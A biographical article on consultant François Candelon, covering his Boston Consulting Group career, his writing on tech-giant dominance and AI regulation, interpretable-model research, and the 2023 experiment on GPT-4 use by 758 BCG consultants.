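# François Candelon: career at Boston Consulting Group, research on AI at work, and move to private equity

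## Education, telecoms and Greater China: 1993 to 2018

François Candelon is a French management consultant who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) in business. He spent about 30 years at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), finishing as head of its think tank, and then moved into private equity. IPEM's *François Candelon*, a speaker note from a 2026 industry event, lists him as an operating partner at the Paris firm Seven2. Outside consulting, he is best known for co-authoring a 2023 experimental study in which 758 BCG consultants did business tasks with and without the AI model GPT-4. The study popularized the phrase "jagged technological frontier".

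BCG sells advice to companies, governments and non-profit bodies, much of it on strategy: which markets to enter, what to buy, how to reorganise. It dates from 1963, and by late 2017 it had more than 90 offices in 50 countries. Its partners own it. A partner wins clients and answers to them for the work, which teams of junior consultants largely carry out, and a senior partner stands a rank higher. (The full title is "managing director and senior partner", which sounds as though the holder runs the company. Many people hold it at once.)

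The BCG Henderson Institute is the firm's internal think tank. It publishes research on business, technology and economics, some of it by partners who still serve clients, as Candelon did in Shanghai. The research also advertises the firm.

His later work deals with two kinds of AI. Predictive AI learns from past data to score, classify or forecast, for example to predict whether a loan applicant will repay or which video a viewer will want next. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, produces new text, code or images on request. Candelon's writing on Chinese technology companies in the late 2010s mostly concerned predictive AI, such as the software that picks videos for each TikTok user.

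### Training and first posts

Candelon graduated from the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines de Paris, according to the career summary that Seven2 (2024) published when it hired him. Both are *grandes écoles*, French schools that are separate from the universities and select students by competitive examination. Polytechnique, which the Ministry of the Armed Forces oversees, teaches a broad range of science with a strong emphasis on mathematics. The École des Mines was founded in the eighteenth century to train mining engineers and now trains general engineers for industry, teaching economics and management alongside technical subjects. Many senior French civil servants and heads of large companies attended one or both schools, so strategy consulting was not an unusual career for a graduate.

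Nearly everything public about his posts at BCG comes from biographies published by his employers and conference hosts. These are short and flattering, and they agree on most points. *François Candelon devient associé value creation portfolio monitoring chez Seven2*, a notice in the French trade publication Hub Finance, lists him as a consultant in 1993, managing director and partner in 2002, and senior partner in 2009. Seven2 gave his age as 56 in July 2024, so he was about 25 when he joined BCG. BCG says he worked in several unnamed European countries and led its global telecommunications work from 2008 to 2012. In those years, smartphones turned telecoms operators into carriers of other companies' services. He next wrote about who keeps the profit from digital markets, and in which countries.

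After his telecoms work, Candelon worked in China as chief operating officer of BCG Greater China, according to Seven2 and *François Candelon*, a profile from the French business school INSEAD. The title normally means running a region's daily business. Both sources also list major Chinese technology companies among his clients, without naming any.

BCG says he spent seven years in China. Delphi Economic Forum's *François Candelon*, another speaker biography, places those years after the telecoms post, and he took over the institute in 2019. The dates of about 2012 to 2019 are therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the author notes to articles from November 2017 and June 2018 both place him in BCG's Shanghai office. BCG Henderson Institute's *François Candelon* places him in the Paris office for more than 30 years, which can't be right as it stands, though Paris may have remained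 his official home office.

### Hegemony or harmony?

*The New Digital World: Hegemony or Harmony?*, a November 2017 article Candelon wrote with Martin Reeves and Daniel Wu, is the fullest statement of his views from the China years. At the time, Reeves directed the BCG Henderson Institute from New York, and Wu worked in BCG's Taipei office.

They first noted that 18 of the 20 internet companies with the highest market value, including 9 of the top 10, were based on the US West Coast or the east coast of China. They then compared growth in market value. Between 2010 and 2016, the combined value of Alphabet (Google's parent), Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple rose by $2.3 trillion, while the 28 other companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American firms, added $1.7 trillion. The five technology companies therefore gained, on average, more than seven times as much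 as the others.

They argue that little of the gain leaves the two coasts. Google and Facebook had 75% of their employees in the United States, and the three big Chinese internet companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, had more than 95% of theirs in China. Insiders and venture capitalists hold much of the stock, so the wealth stays in the region too. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had 55 employees, and its only venture capital backer made 50 times its investment. When a promising company emerges elsewhere, one of the giants may well buy it. The five American companies bought 53 European technology firms from 2011 through 2016, and in many cases, including Skype, the European operation then shrank.

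Candelon and colleagues expected digital business to spread from search, social media and online shopping into cars, banking, health care and retail, and they thought the same companies would lead there because they would bring their advantages with them. In many digital markets, the largest service attracts users because of its size and ends up with nearly the whole market. The leaders also had huge home markets, where they had grown large and built networks of start-ups, suppliers and customers. Amazon had already bought the grocer Whole Foods, Alphabet was working on driverless cars, and Alibaba managed the world's largest money market fund.

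Some of the best evidence against this forecast comes from Candelon. In June 2018, he and two BCG colleagues, Shu Li and Reeves, examined why Western internet companies had done so badly in China in *Lessons From China's Digital Battleground*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. eBay entered in 2002, quickly took 70% of the market and had less than 10% five years later. Amazon's share fell from 15% in 2008 to below 1%. Microsoft's messaging service MSN won 53% of Chinese business users but fell below 5% under competition from Tencent before leaving in 2014. Candelon and his colleagues thought protectionism was an exaggerated excuse. They put more weight on competitive realities that many Western companies had missed, which they traced to China's very different starting point when it entered the digital era.

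If they were right, dominance at home did not carry over to another country even in the same business, and it is hard to see why it should carry over so easily to hospitals and car factories. One could reply that China is a special case, since few countries have local rivals that can learn from serving 700 million internet users.

The 2017 article then compared the digital economy with the European colonial empires. In this comparison, the centre extracts data as a raw material, tax planning keeps most of the resulting wealth from flowing back, and talented people leave for the centre. The analogy is historically loose, since users of a free search engine have not been conquered, but it supported a prediction. Colonies came to want economic as well as political sovereignty, and the authors expected countries on the losing side of the digital economy to want it too. They therefore thought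 the present pattern need not last, and saw three ways it might change.

Governments could build digital walls by taxing or fining foreign platforms or by requiring data to stay inside the country. Studies had already found nearly 300 regulations in 95 countries on where data may be kept. The authors disliked this approach because such barriers harm the economy of the country that imposes them. They cited a 2014 estimate by the European Center for International Political Economy, a think tank, that barriers recently enacted or proposed could cut GDP by 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the European Union and 1.7% in Vietnam.

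The authors wrote that countries could also try to raise champions of their own, but admitted that many had tried and few had succeeded. Their best example was Israel's Yozma, a $100 million venture capital fund that began under state ownership. As a warning, they cited Meetic, a French dating site that struggled with the differing rules and habits of 15 European countries and was eventually bought by its American rival, Match.com. They wanted a unified digital market in Europe and policies that would make it easier for young companies to stay independent. They told established companies more bluntly to put far more into digital business and alliances, since many had done little beyond appointing a chief digital officer with a vague job.

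The remaining possibility was that the Chinese giants would expand abroad with local partners and give other countries an alternative to the Americans. The model was Alibaba's investment in Paytm, an Indian payments company that within two years had become the third-largest mobile payment platform in the world. This is the most hopeful part of the article, but it also calls for the most caution, because Candelon's clients in China included companies of this kind. Nothing indicates that they were involved in writing it, but the author note lists only his office and research interest, and a reader in 2017 would have wanted to know about his clients too.

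### The TED talk and the price of a partnership

On 3 October 2018 Candelon presented the argument at TED@BCG in Toronto, an event that BCG runs with the conference organisation TED and where several of the speakers worked for BCG. According to TED's summary of his talk, *How do we stop the massive inequality dominating the world economy?* (2018), all of the top 20 internet companies came from the United States and China, compared with 18 in the previous year's article. The two figures may not conflict, because the article counted companies on two coasts and the talk counted companies in two countries. An American firm with its head office in Connecticut, for example, would appear only in the second count. Changes in share prices over the year may also have changed the list. *Are China's Digital Companies Ready to Go Global?* (2019), by Candelon, Yang and Wu, again placed all 20 in the two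 countries, 11 of them American.

In the talk, Candelon narrowed the three possibilities of 2017 to one proposal. He argued that governments should stop treating the giants as a threat, as the European Union had done when it fined Google, and instead "tango" with them by forming partnerships that create digital jobs locally. *Reboot* (2018), the TED Blog's account of the event, reports that he thought governments could offer tax incentives and adapted regulation in return.

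So a dominant company would agree because a government pays it to. That is hard to reconcile with the article, in which tax planning was one way the giants kept wealth from the countries that supplied the data. A government that offers tax breaks for local jobs may get the jobs but lose the revenue. It is also bidding against its neighbours, and the company can choose among their offers.

His example was "Digital India", in which Google was working with the Indian government. One initiative was to train two million Indian developers in the latest technologies. This gives Google a larger pool of people to hire from, and developers who know its tools tend to build on them. Google gave up nothing it wanted to keep, so the case is good evidence that a company will join a partnership that already suits it, but not that one would accept a smaller share of the profits, as the "winner-take-less"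 outcome of the 2017 article would require. Two million was also only a target. The number of people who finished the training, or of Indian companies they founded, would be more informative.

Fear looks like a stronger motive, and the 2017 article had used it well. Candelon and his co-authors wrote that the giants did not want a future of closed national markets and angry publics, and would do better to leave something for others. The threat was real, since the European Union had fined Google $2.7 billion that June. The talk presented fines as the alternative to partnership. It would be more accurate to say that they make partnership possible, because a government that has ruled out fines and barriers has little left to bargain with except money. The article estimated that barriers would cost the European Union 0.4% of its GDP, a large loss but one that a rich bloc could credibly threaten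 to bear. The same threat from Vietnam would be less credible, because it would lose 1.7%.

The threat also works much better on American companies than on Chinese ones. Google and Facebook earned more than half of their 2018 revenue abroad. Alibaba earned 8% abroad, Tencent 3% and Baidu less than 1%, according to figures Candelon and colleagues gave in 2019. A company with almost no foreign revenue loses almost no current revenue when a country shuts it out, though it may lose a market it had hoped to enter. The Chinese companies, which the 2017 article had described as the counterweight to the Americans, therefore had the least reason to make concessions.

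The 2019 article came close to conceding this. It drew on interviews with 150 executives at Chinese digital companies, nearly 60% of whom ranked expansion abroad at least as high as expansion at home. Partnerships with local businesses and governments were one way for these companies to win the trust they would need. Alibaba was building a customs and warehousing hub in Malaysia, and its affiliate Lazada was to train 30,000 small and medium-sized firms in Thailand in online trade. But such projects were very expensive, according to the article, and many Chinese companies might decide the return was not worth it while online sales at home were growing by 34% a year. Candelon still held on to the idea. The Delphi Economic Forum biography lists the talk together with later articles on how Europe and Africa could catch up in AI with the support of the American and Chinese giants.

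## Directing the BCG Henderson Institute: AI regulation and transparent models

Candelon was global director of the BCG Henderson Institute from 2019 to 2024. He also led its Tech & Biz Lab, which looked for technologies that might matter to companies and advised executives on them. Nearly all the work the institute credits to him is research, writing or public speaking, though it gives no job description for its director. His subjects were AI as a source of advantage for companies and countries, the effects of AI on society, and "deep tech", meaning products that depend on recent advances in science or engineering.

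He also wrote a monthly column for the business magazine Fortune. BCG (2021) summarised an early one, from April 2021, in which he argued that AI would be critical for companies facing constant uncertainty after the pandemic. Most of the columns have co-authors. Some cover subjects other than AI, including the metaverse (December 2021), synthetic biology (early 2023) and Web3, or internet services built on blockchains (January 2024). Several early columns share their titles with chapters of *The Rise of AI-Powered Companies*, a 2022 book that he edited with Martin Reeves. He continued the column after leaving BCG, and the latest article on Fortune's list is dated 23 November 2026.

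Thinkers50 (2021), an organisation that ranks management thinkers, put him on an eight-person shortlist for its Digital Thinking Award, alongside Sinan Aral of MIT and the robot ethicist Kate Darling. His biographies and the Thinkers50 note on him both mention an article he co-wrote in the academic journal Strategy Science, *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, 2021). The article returns to the subject of his TED talk, the concentration of digital business in a few companies.

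The three authors asked who makes AI and who uses it. They distinguished three layers: the chips, storage and data processing that AI needs; the platforms on which developers build it; and the businesses that apply it. Large technology companies controlled most of the first two layers, and several, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, worked in nearly every part of them. AI's makers also benefit when people use it because an algorithm, unlike a steam engine, can get better with use. It produces data as people use it, and its owner can improve it with that data.

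This led them to question a common argument for public funding of AI, that its benefits spread too widely for private investors to pay for it. If a few companies collect much of the benefit, they can pay. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Candelon's advice in 2018 that governments offer the same companies tax incentives. The evidence included a large survey, 37 interviews with executives and a review of 30 projects by GAMMA, BCG's AI unit. Few academics have access to such projects, though companies that hire BCG may not be typical.

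### What regulators might demand

Candelon's main partner on regulation was Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor of decision sciences and technology management at INSEAD. Evgeniou has some connection to BCG, since the BCG Henderson Institute's page *Theodoros Evgeniou* presents articles of his and lists his four degrees from MIT. In April 2021 the European Union proposed a law on AI. Later that year, the two wrote "AI Regulation Is Coming" for Harvard Business Review with Rodolphe Charme di Carlo and Midas De Bondt of BCG.

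That autumn, Candelon, Charme di Carlo and the same two colleagues made their case to newspaper readers in *What companies can do to prepare for AI regulations*. They expected regulators, who had begun with privacy law and how companies collect data, to turn next to how software uses that data to make decisions, such as approving a loan or marking an exam. They saw risks in unfair results, decisions that nobody can explain, and systems that change as they learn.

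Unfair results mostly come from the data. If past decisions were biased, software that learns from them will repeat the bias and may amplify it. Candelon and his coauthors cited a study that found that software prominent hospitals used to rank patients for kidney transplants discriminated against Black patients. Human decision-makers are biased too, but one flawed algorithm can affect millions of people.

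Programming fairness into the software is hard because people disagree about what fairness is. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. By one reasonable definition, a lender with perfect foresight is fair if it approves all the applicants who would repay and only those, which means approving the two groups at different rates. By another, it is fair if it approves equal shares of both groups, which means either refusing some good borrowers in the first group or accepting some bad ones in the second.

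The authors therefore told companies to consider first how much a decision affects someone's life and whether people accept a machine's judgment on the matter, as they might for a timetable but not for something more subjective. An algorithm that is fair in one country may be unfair in another, and adjusting it for each market costs money, sometimes enough to make a market not worth serving. In some cases a company should leave AI out or have a person review the result. But the authors added that it should also consider how fair human decision-makers are, a comparison that critics of algorithms often skip.

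They distinguished two kinds of explanation a regulator might ask for. A global explanation sets out the rules behind every decision a system makes. A local explanation covers one result, for example by telling a refused applicant what would have had to be different for approval. Their example of a hard case was MYbank, part of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which approved small business loans in under three minutes with no human involved. Its system used more than 3,000 pieces of data, so a global explanation was practically impossible. They concluded that explanation "comes at a stiff price" and may not always be worth it.

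Systems that keep learning can also make inconsistent decisions. The same applicant might get a loan on Monday and be refused on Tuesday because new data changed the algorithm overnight. A company can lock the algorithm, and the authors advised considering this when the stakes are high, but it then loses some of the improvement that learning brings. They also wanted staff to monitor algorithms in use, perhaps under the chief risk officer. They warned that companies that delayed these measures might provoke stricter rules than necessary.

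In their Fortune column of 3 September 2021, *With A.I., business leaders must prioritize safety over speed*, Candelon and Evgeniou made much the same argument, using the Apple Card as their example. A Danish customer had reported that Apple's credit card gave him a limit 20 times his wife's, although her credit score was higher. New York's financial regulator later cleared Apple of discrimination, though only after the company had quietly raised wives' limits, according to the column. Candelon and Evgeniou wrote that the problem "may well have affected tens of thousands of women". They were guessing from the number of cardholders and a few public complaints, and the regulator's finding counts against their guess.

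"Safety" in the column's headline mostly means fairness to people whom software judges, and avoiding the lawsuits and bad publicity that unfairness brings a company. The harms to people it covers are unfair credit limits, questionable exam marks, inappropriate use of algorithms in hiring, and unequal treatment of patients. It also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2016 behaved in ways its makers had not anticipated. The column does not discuss AI that helps criminals build weapons or that escapes human control, which many people now mean by AI safety.

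Ant also illustrated a trade problem. Its credit scoring system combined thousands of inputs from Alibaba's businesses, and even regulators would struggle to follow it. Candelon and Evgeniou thought Ant might be unable to use the system in countries that demanded more explanation, even if it worked well. They assumed that making it more explainable would reduce its accuracy, writing that easier-to-explain algorithms "are usually less accurate".

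### Seven rules or a thousand trees

By May 2023 Candelon and Evgeniou had largely changed their minds. They wrote "AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent" for Harvard Business Review with David Martens of the University of Antwerp, telling companies to try simple models first. The evidence came from *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022), published in the Journal of Big Data. Candelon did not co-author that paper, but he helped bring its result to managers.

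The paper compared white-box models, which have few enough rules for a person to follow their decisions, with black-box models, which do not. For example, a hypothetical lender uses a white-box model that rejects anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,350 towards debts is at 45%, so the lender refuses her. The lender can tell her exactly why, and that she would pass if her payments fell to €1,200. Anyone can also check the rules for bias before the lender uses them.

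The same lender could use a random forest, a black-box model made of many decision trees that each vote on the applicant. If 290 of 500 trees vote to refuse her, the lender refuses her. A person could read one tree but could not keep track of all 500. The lender can still give her a local explanation by changing her figures one at a time until the result changes, but nobody can state the general policy in a form that she or a regulator could check.

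Goethals and her co-authors ran this kind of comparison on 90 public datasets. Each was a table with a yes-or-no outcome, and the models learned from three-quarters of the table and predicted the outcomes for the rest. The white boxes were decision trees, lists of rules and linear formulas, limited to seven elements because research on short-term memory suggests that people can handle about that many. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and very large versions of the simple models. For each dataset, the researchers compared the best white box with the best black box.

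Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, precision is the share of flagged borrowers who default, and recall is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. A model that flags everyone has perfect recall but low precision when defaults are rare, so its F1 score is low.

On most datasets, the best black-box and white-box models performed similarly. On a few, the black box did much better, and on a few others, the white box did. Black boxes did better where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes well. Noise (errors and irrelevant information) tended to reduce their advantage, perhaps because a flexible model learns the noise as well.

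INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an adaptation of the Harvard Business Review article, reports the best-known number from this work, that a company could use a white-box model "without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70% of the datasets. In the journal paper, a very similar figure means the opposite, as the best black box scored higher on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The white box did at least as well on the other 28.

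The version for managers may also count datasets where the black box performed only negligibly better, though it gives no cut-off. It may use plain accuracy instead of the F1 score, or someone may have reversed the figure. The safer summary is that black boxes usually performed better, but usually only slightly. That still supports trying a white box first, but it does not support telling a bank that a white box will perform at least as well seven times out of ten.

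How much a small gap in accuracy matters depends on the use. INSEAD Knowledge describes a simple model of loan defaults that was just under 1% less accurate than a black box. If that means one percentage point, a lender judging 10,000 applicants would make up to 100 more mistakes, either making bad loans or refusing people who would have repaid. A large bank might pay a good deal to avoid those mistakes, but with the simple model it would also save money on monitoring, complaints and legal risk, and might find errors in the model's rules that a black box would have hidden.

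The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had gone further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calling the necessary trade-off between accuracy and being understandable a myth. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of a general trade-off, but that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy. A model with 15 rules, rather than the limit of seven, is harder to memorise but still quite readable on paper, and it may close some of the gap. The Antwerp and INSEAD researchers therefore gave white boxes a hard test, and their results probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a model that a regulator could follow.

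They also found a partial remedy, which is to train a white-box model on a black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. The black box may already have filtered out some of the noise in those outcomes. On datasets where black boxes had performed better, this made the small white-box models somewhat more accurate on average.

Candelon and his co-authors accepted that a black box may be the only workable choice for images, sound, video and generative AI. The 90 tables don't cover those uses, and generative AI was about to get most of the attention. But credit data usually does come in tables, so the finding weakens the assumption Candelon and Evgeniou had made in writing about Ant, that accurate lending needs thousands of inputs. Someone would have to test a small model on Ant's borrowers to know whether that assumption was wrong.

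INSEAD Knowledge also states that white-box models are the only option where the law requires companies to explain decisions, citing American credit law as an example. That goes too far, because the law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused, which is a local explanation. In 2021, Candelon and his three co-authors had treated this as a separate and smaller demand than opening up the whole system.

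### Regulation as an opportunity

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, Candelon, Rulf and three other BCG colleagues published a more optimistic article, *Why AI Regulation Is an Opportunity for CEOs*. They recommended that a company combine all the digital laws it faces into one list of requirements, with branches for countries whose rules conflict. A central committee under a chief AI ethics officer would manage the list. They also advised companies to share their expertise with the people writing the rules and to use regulatory "sandboxes", where a firm can try a product under official supervision.

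Their example was a European bank whose generative AI tool summarises a customer's situation and suggests what an adviser should say. Privacy law would apply immediately. They expected the AI Act to class the tool as high-risk because it might discriminate when advising on a customer's creditworthiness. The bank would then have to assess the tool, add information to a public database and obtain EU certification before launch. They overstated the last requirement, since the Act as adopted lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

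BCG has an interest here because it sells advice to companies that must comply, and the article tells them that a single framework needs "a significant upfront investment". A consultancy can earn money from complicated rules whether its clients see them as a burden or an opportunity. Keeping one list of overlapping requirements is still sensible, and a company could do it without hiring anyone.

The evidence for an opportunity is thinner. One example is India's payments system, where banks and government built a common standard and the country came to handle nearly 40% of the world's digital payment transactions. The other is an EU directive that opened the payments market to new companies. In both cases governments created a market or let competitors into one, but AI rules mostly require companies to audit their software or explain a refusal, and neither example shows a company gaining from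 that. The white-box study would have been better evidence, because it suggests that a lender can sometimes satisfy a regulator at little cost.

The authors also cited a BCG survey of 600 established companies in six countries, 61% of which reported a lack of necessary AI regulation. Such companies may sincerely want clear rules, but they can also afford compliance staff more easily than start-ups can, so rules they help write may protect them from competition. Candelon had worried in 2017 about giants keeping newcomers down, but in this article the authors did not consider that regulation could help giants do so.

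The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to HEC Paris, a French business school, the Act's first bans were already in force in 2025. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* confirms that the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Most requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, the requirements for credit scoring would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

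### Surveys with MIT Sloan Management Review

Regulation was one reason companies hesitated over AI. Another was that many had tried it and gained little. Candelon studied this second problem through annual reports by BCG, which sponsored them, and MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of MIT's business school. The lead academic, Sam Ransbotham, taught at Boston College, so MIT contributed mainly the magazine and its research staff. Candelon was not an author of the 2019 report by Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, *Winning With AI*, but he is listed as an author of the next three.

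The 2020 report drew on a survey of more than 3,000 managers in 112 countries. According to BCG's *Annual MIT Sloan Management Review—Boston Consulting Group Study Finds Significant Financial Benefits* (2020), 57% of respondents said their companies were testing or using AI, but only about one company in ten earned significant financial benefits from it. Better infrastructure, staff and strategy raised a company's chances of earning such benefits by 19%, wider use of AI by another 18%, and arrangements for people and AI to learn from each other by another 34%. Candelon said that older companies could succeed too, and named Repsol, Airtel and Walmart as examples. In 2017 he had expected the internet giants to lead as digital business spread into other industries.

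For *The Cultural Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in the Enterprise* (2021), Ransbotham, Candelon and colleagues interviewed 18 executives alongside that year's survey. They reported that AI could improve finances and also help teams work together better and take more pride in their work.

The following year's report, *Achieving Individual — and Organizational — Value With AI*, was about individual workers. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,741 managers and interviewed 17 executives. They found that 64% got at least moderate personal value from AI and only 8% were less satisfied with their jobs because of it. Organisations whose employees got value from AI were 5.9 times as likely to gain significant financial benefits. Making AI compulsory tripled the likelihood of regular use, while building trust in AI only doubled that likelihood.

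The researchers took the 5.9 figure as evidence that companies do not gain from AI at their workers' expense. But the figure is based on managers' opinions, and a manager who is enthusiastic about AI will tend to say that it helps both him and his company. A good system could also help both without one benefit causing the other. And many respondents were unsure what they were judging. At first 66% said they used AI little or not at all at work, but when the researchers listed specific products, 43% of that group said they used some of them at least sometimes.

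In 2023, Candelon helped run an experiment to test whether AI improved the work of BCG consultants. The researchers gave AI to some consultants, withheld it from others and graded the results.

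## The 2023 experiment with 758 consultants

The experiment grew out of a visit by Candelon and his team to Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School. Companies were starting to adopt generative AI, but nobody was approaching it scientifically, Lakhani recalled in CXOTalk's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* (2024), a joint interview with Candelon. Candelon gave a similar reason in the WSJ podcast interview *The Best Way to Work With AI*, saying that people had said a lot about the technology and little about how to adopt it. BCG could offer hundreds of skilled professionals doing work close to their real jobs, which academics rarely get. Its chief executive emailed the whole company to ask for volunteers, and 758 junior consultants, about 7% of BCG's staff at that level, finished the study.

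Nine people wrote up the experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and Lakhani worked at Harvard, Ethan Mollick at the Wharton School, Hila Lifshitz at Warwick Business School and Katherine Kellogg at MIT. Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and Candelon, listed eighth, worked at BCG. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The journal Organization Science published a revised version under the same title two and a half years later (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

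In the journal version, the authors credit Candelon with helping to start the collaboration. He, Krayer and Rajendran also arranged access to BCG's staff, helped run the experiment and supported some of the analysis. The authors name Dell'Acqua and Lakhani as the designers, whereas BCG's article says that BCG designed the study with input from the academics. According to both accounts, BCG staff helped create the tasks. BCG collected the data, and the authors, including the three from BCG, analysed them. Lakhani was an adviser to BCG and had once worked there.

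So a firm that sells advice on AI helped measure how AI affected its own staff's work. Two features of the design reduce the risk of bias. The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, so the groups should differ, on average, only in that respect. They also preregistered their measures and main analyses, which made it harder to pick flattering ones later. But the preregistration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail, so it is a better safeguard against biased measurement than against biased interpretation.

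### A shoe launch and a clothing company

About half the consultants, 385 people, had 90 minutes to plan the launch of a shoe for a neglected market or sport. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into groups of customers, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers called these tasks "inside the frontier" because they had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do them well when given simple requests.

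The other 373 had up to an hour for a single case "outside the frontier". In the case, the head of Kleding, an invented clothing company with brands for men, women and children, wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to be enough on its own. The researchers based the case on the kind BCG uses in job interviews.

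Every consultant first worked without AI on a task similar to the main one, which provided a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting (writing requests for the AI). The consultants had good reason to try, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors heard who the top 20% were.

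The journal version gives these averages:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Shoe launch: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

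On the shoe launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. Graders, who did not know which consultants had used AI, scored the GPT-4 users' answers about 32% higher.

Weaker consultants seemed to gain most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (D^3 Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that people in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. GPT-4 probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because people who score badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better the next time with or without help. The comparison covers only people who had GPT-4. The same figures for consultants without AI would show how much of the difference would have appeared anyway.

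GPT-4 lowered consultants' accuracy on the brand case. The two groups that had it averaged 65.3% correct answers, compared with 84.5% for the group without it. This is a fall of 19.2 percentage points, or a relative fall of 22.7%, which BCG rounded to 23%. The journal article gives the fall correctly in its discussion, but its abstract has "19% less likely", which confuses percentage points with percent. Kalman and Wan (2026) make the same mistake in *Harnessing Abundance*.

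Graders who had not been told the right brand rated each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and reasoning. They preferred the recommendations written with GPT-4, even when the consultant had chosen the wrong brand. A BCG partner who judged a junior's work by how well it was argued would therefore have had little indication that the recommendation was wrong.

The guide to prompting apparently made matters worse, although it warned that GPT-4 can fail at this kind of reasoning. In BCG's article, Candelon and his co-authors wondered whether training had made people overconfident. It may have, but the evidence that the guide did any harm is fairly weak, because a gap as large as the one between 70.6% and 60% would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the guide had no effect. The evidence that GPT-4 itself lowered accuracy is much stronger.

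### Why 40% became 32%

Most people who cite the experiment give a quality gain of 40%, which comes from the working paper. There, consultants without AI averaged 4.1 out of 10 on the shoe launch. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.56 points higher (38%), and those with GPT-4 and the guide scored 1.75 points higher (42.5%). In the journal version, the average without AI is 4.375, and the gains are 1.31 points (29.9%) and 1.48 points (33.9%).

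The consultants and their answers were the same, but the grading had changed. For the working paper, two people, drawn from BCG staff and business school students, graded each answer. For the journal, three business school students graded each answer. Neither version explains the lower figure, so the new grades are only the most likely reason. The higher starting score alone would have reduced 40% only to about 38%. The rest of the drop comes from graders seeing a smaller difference between work done with GPT-4 and work done without it.

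A gain of 32% is still large, but the result fell by a fifth when different people did the marking, so it is less exact than "40%" suggests. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, a definition for managers, still says "as much as 40%".

### How far the results reach

The researchers designed the brand case to mislead GPT-4, testing and revising it until the model's first answer was reliably wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4 fails at consulting work, and a different case could have produced a much smaller or larger fall. It does show that many consultants accepted the model's wrong answer, even though most could solve the case unaided, they had time to spare, and nothing obliged them to use it.

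The two halves of the experiment also measured different things. The brand case had a right answer, but the shoe launch did not, so graders scored it for creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, and nobody could check whether the shoe would sell. When graders scored the brand case for how well it was argued, consultants using GPT-4 scored higher there too, by 18% without the guide and 25% with it. The difference between results inside and outside the frontier may therefore come partly from comparing work that people judge by reading it with work that can turn out to be wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that subjective scores may be biased and call this a key limitation.

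The researchers tried to address this with graders who knew about shoes. Five design students with footwear experience rated the ideas from the first of the 18 tasks for creativity alone, ignoring spelling and grammar. Their ratings showed much smaller gains, 14% with the guide and 11.7% without. Three of the students then graded all 18 tasks and found larger gains than the business students had, about 39% and 36%. So graders with relevant knowledge were not harder to impress overall, though students are not quite the "shoe design experts" the article calls them. GPT-4 may have helped less with coming up with ideas than with turning them into plans and memos.

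The subjects were all early-career volunteers from BCG, which hires about 1% of its applicants and, according to one of its managers, does not count hours in performance reviews as long as work arrives on time. The journal article cites research by Otis and colleagues on small businesses in Kenya that found the reverse of the pattern at BCG, with stronger entrepreneurs gaining from AI advice and weaker ones tending to do worse.

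The percentages in the table are also dated, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, and a current model may well solve the Kleding case at the first attempt.

The unevenness may last longer. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economic theory of why. Suppose an AI model has the right answers only at scattered points and estimates those in between, so that its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise encounter weak spots more often than an average score would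 suggest.

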